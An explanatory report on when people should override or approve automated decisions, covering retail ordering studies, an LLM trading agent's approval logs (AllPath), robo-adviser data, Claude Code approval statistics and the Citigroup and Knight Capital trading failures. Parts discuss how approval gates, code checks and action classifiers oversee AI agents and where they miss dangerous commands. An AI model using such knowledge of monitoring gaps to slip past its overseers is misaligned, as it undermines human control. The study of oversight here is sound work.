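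Supermarket managers had better reasons for overriding their ordering software. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, analysed orders for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They seem to have allowed for two factors the software left out, the work of handling deliveries in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. The researchers then built a rule based on the managers' changes, which spread the work more evenly than the managers did with similar amounts of stock.

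Here the overrides revealed a cost the software had left out, and correcting the software once was better than having managers correct its orders every day. If planners keep moving an agent's deliveries from Monday to Tuesday because the warehouse is full on Mondays, the company should add the warehouse's capacity to the agent's limits.

Other overrides reflect pressure from someone else. At the car-parts retailer, some shops belonged to independent owners. Managers said these owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the software about as often for these shops as for the company's own, but 37% of their overrides for independent shops meant stocking less than the software advised, compared with 7% for company shops, and these decisions tended to be worse. A planner could face the same pressure from their biggest customer when an agent proposes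 to move that customer's containers to a later ship.

### Whether the changes improve forecasts

At the three manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average forecasting error by 3.6 percentage points. Lowering a forecast usually helped, but raising one often did not, and more than a third of the raises were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the companies had banned raises and kept the reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points. They blame the bad raises on optimism, especially about sales promotions. Large changes helped more than small ones, probably because planners make a large change only when they have a good reason.

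*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million AI forecasts at a European retailer. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large reductions were generally accurate, but large increases were more common and often wrong. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products, and there was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked.

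These studies compare the planner's forecast with the software's forecast for the same product and period. Comparing the forecasts planners changed with those they left alone is simpler but can give the wrong answer, because planners tend to change the ones that look unusual. The working paper's figures for the manufacturers illustrate this.

| What the planners did | Software's median error | Median error after review |
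|---|---|---|
| Left the forecast alone | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Raised it | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Lowered it | 20.7% | 15.7% |

The planners chose to adjust forecasts on which the software was doing badly, and they reduced the typical error. A company that looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that adjusting forecasts makes them worse. The result also depends on which average is used. Some of the raises were far too large, so the mean error of the raised forecasts increased from 29.1% to 39.6%.

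When forecasters at the British retailer raised a forecast, the average error increased from 32% to 65%. But they were often entering the amount of stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting the most likely sales.

Orders are harder to judge than forecasts because an order affects later stock and sales. If a planner cuts an order from 60 units to 40 and the shop sells all 40, nobody knows how many customers left without buying. For the same reason, planners who lower forecasts may look more accurate than they are. A lower forecast leads to less stock, which limits sales, and the low sales then make the forecast look right. An override also changes the stock from which the software makes its next decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet include this effect in their model.

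### Two experiments with opposite results

A company can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance for which products planners may override the system, then comparing profits between those products and the rest. Two field experiments at spare-parts retailers tested overrides this way and reached opposite results.

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides lowered profit by 5.77% overall, raising it on products with growing sales but lowering it on mature and declining ones.

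Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm, which then did the remaining calculations. Allowing these changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Before it began, the products whose forecasts merchants could change were similar to the others in margin, stock and supplier size.

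The obvious difference is the point at which the merchant stepped in. For example, an algorithm might expect a shop to sell 400 sets of brake pads, add 15% for safety, subtract the 100 sets already on the way, and order 360. A merchant who knows that a new garage is opening nearby might expect sales of 500. If the merchant changes the forecast, the algorithm recalculates and orders 475. If the merchant changes the order instead, they have to work out the safety stock and remember to subtract the 100 sets in transit, and in a hurry they might just order 500.

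The merchants in the 2025 experiment did have useful knowledge about demand. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele shows how good such knowledge has to be. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it. The variance of the final error is then:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The covariance between the forecast's error ε and the merchant's change η is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But the changes also add their own variance, so they reduce the variance of the error only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η).

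For example, say a forecast is 10 units too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, and the merchant always changes it by 10. The error disappears if the merchant picks the right direction and doubles to 20 otherwise. To reduce the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, the merchant has to be right more than 75% of the time. If the merchant changes the forecast by only five units, the threshold falls to 62.5%. Planners at the three British manufacturers got the direction right for 55% of their smaller raises and 74% of their larger ones, which is consistent with how little the raises helped. In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130.

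### Does the point of intervention explain the difference?

Different shares of growing products could also explain part, but not all, of the difference between the two experiments' results. Merchants did well on growing products in both experiments, but these made up only 3% of the products in the 2025 experiment. Merchants in that experiment also raised profit on established products with high margins, while in 2020 they lowered it on mature ones.

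The forecasts partly support the idea that merchants helped by supplying better inputs. Their adjustments cut the algorithm's mean squared error, scaled for the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35 for growing products and from 2.55 to 1.81 for products in the top half by margin. But better forecasts can't be the only way merchants raised profit, because they added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, with no detectable difference in forecast improvement.

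Other evidence suggests that changing inputs is not always better than changing the final order. The British retailer's forecasters turned an input, the sales forecast, into a figure that already included some safety stock. If an ordering system treats that figure as likely sales and adds its own safety stock, the shop gets safety stock twice. In the classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, people helped when they changed the final order but not when they wrote guidance for the model beforehand.

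The two retail experiments also took place at different times and used different tools. A company could test whether the point of intervention matters for its own planners by randomly dividing products into three groups: one fully automated, one in which planners can change the forecast, and one in which they can change the order. Until someone does this, the point of intervention is a plausible explanation supported by only one pair of experiments. It would still be sensible to let planners correct a fact separately from changing the decision. With the rerouting agent, a planner could enter that a customer can wait five days and let the agent choose the ship again.

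The 2025 results show more clearly where merchants' adjustments raised profit. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin, which is unit sales times margin per unit. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the net gain from adjustments and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, adjustments reduced profit slightly. The retailer could have kept nearly all of the gain by having merchants review only the top fifth of products, which it could have identified before the year began. This agrees with the cost model, in which a review is worth more when a mistake costs more.

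### When the software's order is final

Buyers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had been free to ignore an algorithm's recommendations. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which the algorithm's orders were final. The algorithm ran out of stock less often than human buyers did and held less inventory.

During China's COVID-19 lockdowns, human buyers placed larger orders than the algorithm did and still ran out of stock more often, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Every retailer wanted more stock, so large orders took longer to arrive. The most advanced version of the algorithm predicted how suppliers would respond. It might estimate that an order of twice the normal size would take 30% longer and that the supplier would deliver 20% less of it. The buyers' panic also caused a bullwhip effect.

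Planners often justify their right to override by pointing to emergencies, when the past is a poor guide. In this emergency they made matters worse. Their mistake was understandable, since each buyer saw the empty shelf but not the queue at the supplier. A planner who rebooks containers when a port closes could easily make the same mistake.

By November 2021, when the test on Alibaba's Tmall Mart site ended, algorithms were ordering more than half of the products, including all the slow sellers, such as toilet brushes. This cut the number of products each buyer managed by 70%. Buyers still handled the best sellers, frequently promoted products, and conversations with suppliers, who may share information that isn't in any database. For goods with sales of $10 million a day, the researchers estimate a gain of up to $31 million a year, or a little under 1% of sales.

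Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, and some of the gain may come from a better algorithm rather than from removing the override. Still, the spare-parts results support a similar division of labour, in which people look after the most important products and nobody approves the rest one by one.

Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that gave some stores a simple system that recommended orders based on a moving average of past sales. Managers remained in charge of ordering. Compared with stores that didn't receive the system, these stores improved their service level by 2.9% without extra stock, and their managers spent 36.5% less time a day on ordering. Sales and revenue did not change detectably.

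Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger amounts than the system recommended, and told the researchers that they expected demand to rise before the system could detect it. They delayed orders for slow-selling items. Li and colleagues conclude that the managers' discretion complemented the system. That may be right, but the experiment compared managers with the system to managers without it. Measuring what the overrides added would also have required stores where the system ordered by itself.

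### Whether people step in at the right times

Managers at the car-parts retailer overrode 48% of recommendations. By a rough estimate, they probably shouldn't have done so in 38% of all cases, which means about four in five overrides were mistakes. In another estimated 10% of cases, they left a recommendation alone when they could have improved it.

It follows that about 20% of recommendations needed a change, and managers correctly changed about half of those. They also changed nearly half of the good recommendations. In the cost model's terms, d and f were both close to 50%, so managers were about as likely to override a good recommendation as a bad one. The estimate is approximate because it counts every mistaken override as a change to a good recommendation, and some may have been changes in the wrong direction to a bad one.

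If planners blocked 50% of container bookings, the approval gate would lose more money than it saved. At a 2% error rate and $2,000 for each good booking blocked, wrongly blocked bookings would cost the importer about $980 per booking reviewed, while even a perfect reviewer would save only $800. Companies may tolerate such high override rates for stock levels because a slight change to a stock level costs much less than a blocked booking.

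Managers may even intervene most when there is least need. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a talk about a similar field experiment in stores, describes a "compliance trap" in which managers followed the algorithm least when it was most precise and most when it was least precise. It suggests that people trust their own judgment when demand is steady and the task looks easy, and turn to the algorithm when the task gets hard.

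In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. Planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. They also reacted more strongly to errors when they knew the system was AI, which suggests that a few early mistakes by a new agent could lead to a long period of unnecessary overrides.

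The evidence conflicts on whether software can solve the timing problem by sending its most uncertain cases to a person. At the car-parts retailer, managers added value on new parts and parts with volatile demand. But *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a field experiment in retail, found that people helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. Volatile demand may be unpredictable, in which case the planner can't improve the forecast either.

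A better test may be whether the planner knows a specific fact that the software doesn't, such as a strike at a supplier. John Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, advises forecasters to step in only then. A company can check whether its planners follow this advice if they record the reason for each override and someone later compares the reasons with the results. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies the two researchers observed recorded them effectively.

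## Field data from portfolios and deployed agents

Planners at retailers and manufacturers change many of the figures their software proposes. In investing, the most detailed record of someone supervising a language-model agent is *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which covers one trading agent over seven and a half weeks. Zhang, the paper's first author, is also the agent's operator. Larger datasets cover robo-advisers, which are simpler and usually older programs, and coding agents, which do different work but have far more users.

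### How AllPath works

AllPath trades American shares and options on a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. It keeps a file for each strategy, with the reason for holding a share and rules such as selling everything if the price falls below $170. The file also records whether the strategy is active and whether its orders need approval.

While the market is open, ordinary code checks the rules of every active strategy against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. If a price triggers a rule, the code either places the order or queues it for the operator, as the file specifies.

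The language model works mainly after the market closes, when it reviews the day, writes a report and can propose changes to the strategies. In these sessions it has no tool for placing orders or approving anything. The operator can also discuss strategies with the model in a chat, which can lead to further proposals.

The operator therefore supervises both individual trades and the rules that produce them. Approving a rule can permit trades for weeks.

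### With approval and without it

From August 11 to August 27, 2026, every change to a strategy needed the operator's approval. The agent's nightly reviews produced six proposals, of which the operator approved four and vetoed two. The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours. The shortest was 11 minutes, and the longest was 80.7 hours, over a weekend.

One of the approved changes corrected a serious mistake. The strategy for Nvidia shares allowed further purchases only while the position's weight was below 12, meaning 12% of the portfolio. But the system expressed weights as decimals, with 1 meaning the whole portfolio, so the limit could never have stopped a purchase. The agent noticed this and rewrote the limits as decimals.

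In both vetoes, the operator disagreed with the agent about the market. Chip shares had risen so far that rules for buying after a fall could no longer trigger, and the agent proposed buying near the current price. The operator believed the chip industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. Both proposals had passed every code check. Zhang and Li don't report the account's return, and a few weeks of returns couldn't have shown whether the vetoes prevented mistakes or blocked good changes.

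From the evening of August 27 until October 2, proposals from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. All 56 passed and took effect, each within about two minutes. Changes drafted in the chat still needed the operator's approval. The operator approved 53 of these 57 proposals and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully the operator read the proposals, because some made changes the operator wanted.

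The operator also kept reviewing the automatic changes after they took effect. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, using the chat, at a median of eight days after the agent added them. Four of the 11 were versions of the same rule about selling options, which the agent had added to four strategies on one day and the operator removed from all four on another, so the 11 removals represent fewer than 11 separate judgments. However, the operator had little time to remove rules that the agent added near the end of the period.

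Zhang and Li point out that a removal doesn't prove the rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. The agent also edited 67 conditions in existing rules, and none later went back to its previous value.

In their view, human oversight continued after the approval gate was gone, but it took place about a week later. The effect of that delay depends on the rule. A rule that waits for a 15% fall in price may not trigger within eight days. But if an unwanted rule costs a fund $500 a day, it will have cost $4,000 by the time somebody removes it.

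### What the code, the agent and the operator caught

When the agent proposes a rule change, the code checks only that the strategy file is identical to the one from which the agent drafted the proposal, that the version number goes up, and that the proposal changes nothing except the rules and the reasons for the investment. The agent therefore can't turn off the monitoring of a strategy or give itself permission to trade without approval.

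The first check prevents an old proposal from undoing a newer decision. Suppose the agent drafts a change on Monday night, and on Tuesday morning the operator tightens a stop-loss, a rule that sells a share once it falls to a set price. If the operator then approved Monday's draft, the looser stop-loss would come back. An independent reviewer found this fault while testing the system before release, and the code now voids such drafts.

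None of the 119 proposals failed these checks. The code helped by keeping changes consistent, as when it cancelled the three outdated chat drafts, but it can't check whether a stop-loss price is sensible.

Hard limits cap the value of each order and the number of orders a day. The value cap deliberately exempts orders to close an option position, because blocking them could trap the operator in a losing position. AllPath also has a circuit breaker that restores the approval requirement for the agent's rule changes if the account falls too far below its peak. The breaker never tripped, so its usefulness is untested.

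The agent caught the mistake in the Nvidia limits, and a later nightly review removed two rules that an earlier one had added. In its notes on past trades, the agent also recorded that the operator took roughly 20 to 120 minutes to approve an order, long enough for the price of a volatile share to move back. A sale of Micron shares that should have happened above $1,050 went through at $1,038, 1.1% lower. On the fund's $3 million sale, the same percentage drop would cost about $34,000. The price could just as easily have risen during the wait, but the agent would have had less reason to record it.

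### Faults that the screens did not show

The most important problems the operator caught were unrelated to approving proposals. In one case, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The monitoring code skips drafts, so no stop-loss was active and a crash would not have triggered a sale. Every page still displayed the strategies as usual.

An approval gate can't catch this kind of fault, because a person is asked for a decision only when the agent proposes something. An importer could have the same problem if its rerouting agent stopped monitoring 40 containers. The planner would receive no alerts, just as if the containers were on time. AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy that the code is skipping and shows the time since the last check.

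In another incident, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the order as submitted and marked five single-use rules as used, although no trades existed. This happened during the weeks of automatic rule changes, and the operator found it by reading the journal. The system now treats a missing order number as an error.

A smaller fault was in the wording on a screen. The system submitted an order at 16:27 on a Monday, but the screen made it look already filled, and the operator believed this for 17 hours. The order was filled at 9:34 on Tuesday. Submission and execution now have separate labels everywhere.

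The approval screen now also recalculates the facts each time the operator opens it, so it shows what approval would do at that moment. In Zhang and Li's sample screen, a rule proposes buying $2,000 of AMD shares because the price has fallen below $155. By the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15, 6.2% higher than when the rule triggered. The screen shows both prices, so the operator can see that the dip is over. It also shows whether the market is open and, for a rule change, how the proposal differs from the current file.

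These changes are sensible, but Zhang and Li did not test whether they help an operator catch more mistakes. The paper catalogues 20 faults and design decisions, only six of which come from live operation. The operator explained the vetoes from memory about two weeks after the second one. The periods with and without approval came one after the other, in different market conditions, so their results can't show which arrangement was safer, and Zhang and Li don't claim that they do. The operator had no money at stake on the paper account, and someone with real losses might check more carefully or override more nervously.

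### Savers who must accept each rebalancing

Studies of robo-advisers cover many more people, whose own money was at stake. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) is the closest of these to the rebalancing agent. It follows employees in French workplace savings plans, where an asset manager introduced a robo-adviser in August 2017. The program recommends a portfolio and emails savers when their holdings drift too far from it. Savers then have to log in and accept the rebalancing, so this is human-in-the-loop supervision. Brière works for Amundi, whose subsidiary supplied the account data.

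Only about 2% of eligible employees had subscribed to the service by November 2018. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings than before. They logged in about 0.3 times more a month, compared with an average of once a month, and the increase continued after the month they signed up.

Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months and rebalanced after 44% of alerts. When they rebalanced, for whatever reason, they followed the program's recommendation about 85% of the time.

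Bianchi and Brière estimate the cost of this inaction by recalculating each subscriber's returns as if the program had rebalanced immediately after every alert. Returns would have been higher by 0.054 percentage points a year, although the paper's introduction gives 0.025. Accounts would have grown 12.85% over the whole period with automatic rebalancing, compared with 12.61% without it, which fits the larger figure better. At that rate, the difference is about €19 a year on the average account of €34,811 and would be $27,000 a year on a $50 million fund.

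Subscribers' results varied widely around the average. About one in 20 lost at least 2.9 percentage points a year by keeping control, while one in 20 gained at least 1.3 points.

Market conditions mattered more than subscribers' age, sex or wealth. Subscribers rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts during the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. Rebalancing after share prices fall means buying shares, probably when people least want to. A fund that requires its manager to approve every rebalancing should therefore expect the most hesitation after a crash. Hesitation can be right if the manager has information the agent lacks, but the fund departs from its investment policy for as long as the manager waits.

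Subscribers' annual returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points relative to those of employees who began to sign up but then declined. Part of the increase came from holding more shares. Bianchi and Brière attribute a little under half of the increase to rebalancing, based on a comparison with people whose portfolios were already close to the program's recommendation. Subscribers chose to join, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gain. Still, subscribers seem to have gotten most of the benefit of rebalancing from a program that only gave advice.

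Control cost the robo-adviser clients in Kim and colleagues' study far more than it cost the French savers. The clients kept rebalancing by hand, while the savers mostly accepted the program's trades or ignored them. The cost of leaving a person in control may therefore depend on how often that person makes their own trades.

### Switching the program off

Another way to supervise a robo-adviser is to decide when it runs. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied 4,374 people who lent money to strangers through a Chinese website. From April 2015, lenders could let a program choose loans for them and turn it off at any time. By June 2016, when the data end, 63% of the lenders had used it at least once.

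Lenders used the program less after a month in which more of its loans had defaulted. They did not respond to its overall return, and defaults from two months earlier made no detectable difference. They seem to have reacted to recent, visible failures, much like the investors in the Mannheim experiment.

Lenders who varied their use of the program more had slightly lower returns. For the average lender, with more than 350,000 yuan in completed loans, a 10% increase in this variation was associated with a loss of about 235 yuan a year. Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to let the program do the work.

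Their data don't fully support that conclusion. Lenders changed their use of the program after defaults, so poor returns may have caused the switching. Ge and colleagues compared similar lenders to reduce this problem, but two lenders of the same age and experience can still have different luck. In the same estimates, lenders who gave the program a larger share of their loans also earned less. The study is good evidence that people react to a program's latest failures, but it only weakly supports the claim that leaving the program on would have earned them more.

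American investors in a hybrid service switched off much less often. A program managed the portfolio while a human adviser explained it and helped with matters such as tax. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) analysed the service's records from 2014 to 2018, and an earlier draft identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. The average client was 64 years old and had about $758,000 in the service.

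The service assigned clients to whichever adviser was available, which is close to random assignment. Greig and colleagues could therefore compare clients of advisers who usually retained their clients with clients of advisers who lost more of them.

| | Advisers who kept more clients | Advisers who lost more clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who left, per year | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Clients who left, per month, when their average return was positive | 0.33% | 0.44% |
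| Clients who left, per month, when their average return was negative | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Time with the adviser, per year | 133 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Time on the service's website, per year | 401 minutes | 467 minutes |

Clients seldom asked for a human, and advisers scheduled the vast majority of the meetings. The advisers who kept more clients arranged more meetings in normal times. The other advisers spent more time with their clients after markets fell but still lost more of them. The most common reason clients gave for leaving, at 29%, was that they wanted to manage their own money.

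The choice of adviser had no significant effect on a client's portfolio or returns. Advisers instead helped clients stay with the program, especially after losses. That is valuable if the program is good, but the same reassurance could keep people with a bad one. A company should therefore not treat its managers' confidence in a trading agent as evidence that they are checking it.

### When staff change a quantitative model

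At a professional fund, staff can also change the model that chooses the trades. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) cites Two Sigma Investments, where a researcher modified live trading models for nearly four years without adequate supervision. The firm settled charges with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for $90 million in January 2025.

A change to a model affects all the trades that follow, like a change to one of AllPath's rules. Someone approving the trades one at a time would probably have seen ordinary orders. With a record of every version of the model, a reviewer independent of the researcher could at least have seen that it had changed.

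The Two Sigma case doesn't show how often fund managers reject a model's trades, or whether they make money by doing so. The two experiments at spare-parts retailers suggest that rejecting trades could either make or lose money. To find out, a fund would have to record each trade the model proposed, what the manager did instead, and how both turned out. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?*, an opinion piece on CFA Institute's blog, recommends that investment committees regularly review where overrides have occurred and how often an agent comes close to its limits.

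Researchers who study trading agents don't often collect this information either. Ren and colleagues rank ten kinds of record by how often studies include them, and human approvals and overrides come eighth. Most studies therefore can't show whether a good result came from the agent or from someone who corrected it.

### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

The largest logs of people supervising agents come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Most of its findings about approvals and interruptions concern Claude Code, an agent that people use overwhelmingly to write software.

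At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

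Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

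The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A rerouting agent that asks "can this customer wait five days?" could get knowledge that a planner has and it lacks. But Anthropic did not measure whether the agent asked at the right moments.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on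 complex ones. In one group of calls, agents traded cryptocurrency with very little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

These rates are a poor guide to what a fund or an importer should expect. Programmers can usually test an agent's code and undo a bad change before anyone uses it, so letting the agent work and interrupting it later is safer in coding than in trading. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take more effort in finance, so trust in agents could grow more slowly there.

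### How closely people look at what they approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as theories of approval fatigue predict. A separate program that checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to explain why this program would replace manual approval as the default, so it was arguing for its own product. The testers were also working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects,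 which may have made them less careful.

In the cost model, if planners caught only 13.6% of wrong container bookings, approval would prevent an average loss of $109 per booking, about half of what approval costs. A reviewer who sees only the actions a program has already allowed may add even less. In the experiment, the program missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them (5%). They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, so the commands the program missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

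Users examined plans much more closely, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. The table shows this rate alongside the figures from investing.

| What the person had to decide on | Result |
|---|---|
| AllPath, rule changes from the nightly review | 4 of 6 approved |
| AllPath, rule changes drafted in the chat | 53 of 57 approved |
| AllPath, share orders | 11 of 12 approved |
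| French savers, alerts to rebalance | 44% led to a rebalancing |
| Claude Code, single actions | 97% approved |
| Claude Code, plans | 61% approved |

Claude Code's users refused plans far more often than single actions. AllPath's operator refused two of the six rule changes from the nightly review and only one of the 12 share orders, but also refused only one of the 57 rule changes drafted in the chat. Six rule changes and 12 orders are very few, and a user may reject a plan just to get a better draft. But a plan also gives a reviewer more to disagree with. A fund manager can object to selling $3 million of shares the week before a client's withdrawal, but would find little to object to in one of 60 small orders.

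## Case reports: failures in which a person was present

Approval logs rarely record what a supervisor was looking at when something went wrong. After a large loss, investigators sometimes reconstruct events minute by minute and establish who was supervising, what they could see, how long they had, what stopped the loss, and which control would have been enough. The two most detailed accounts are of trading systems that did not use a language model, at Citigroup in 2022 and Knight Capital in 2012. Accounts of AI agents that buy stock are newer, less thorough, and involve much smaller sums.

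### Citigroup, May 2022

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit cost about $7,684, so the system created orders in 349 different shares worth $444 billion. Britain's two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024) describing the case.

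The trader checked the size of the order, but in the one field that was wrong. That field multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million would expect to see. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard limits, and the other 646 were soft warnings that the trader could dismiss. A soft warning about the size of the whole order gave no figure because the price data were missing. Without scrolling down, the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". A final confirmation box then displayed the correct value of the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

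| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancelled them before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

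The algorithm that received the orders was designed to spread them over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the total, when the trader cancelled everything at 09:10. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A separate desk normally monitored these orders, but it was short of staff because of planned leave and at 08:48 had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the covering desk received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. Its staff did not act on them. They were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team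 emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and got no reply.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 on a separate screen that displayed the desk's overall position. The trader expected a positive position of $1.075 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The 711 warnings had not alerted the trader to the mistake, but this figure did, probably because the trader knew what it should be. Relying on an expected figure had misled the trader eleven minutes earlier, when a broken field happened to display it.

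The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had not. A hard limit of 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled every order. Citigroup applied that limit to orders sent directly to an exchange, but not to orders sent through the algorithm.

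The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on an order for any one share. The average mistaken order was about $1.3 billion, so most passed, even though they were more than 7,000 times as large as the trader intended. Another check suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

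Citigroup has since limited a whole order to $4 billion and the order for any one stock to $250 million. These limits would stop a repeat of the error, but not a smaller one. If a trader typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the total would be far below the new limit, and the average order for a single stock would be under $2 million. The firm would probably still depend on the trader reading a soft warning, which appears when the total exceeds $100 million.

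### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that ran this software missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested the function.

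In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that on August 1, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of employees between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

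When trading began, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's internal accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

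Nothing connected the $2 million limit to the software that sent the orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Ordinary code could have reacted in that time, which was too short for any supervisor.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

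| | Citigroup | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Just before the orders went out | 89 minutes before the market opened |
| First sign of trouble that a responsible person noticed | 11 minutes after the orders went out | At the opening |
| Time from noticing to stopping | About 3½ minutes | Most of 45 minutes |
| Loss | $48 million | Over $460 million |
| Average loss per minute of trading | $3.5 million | $10 million |

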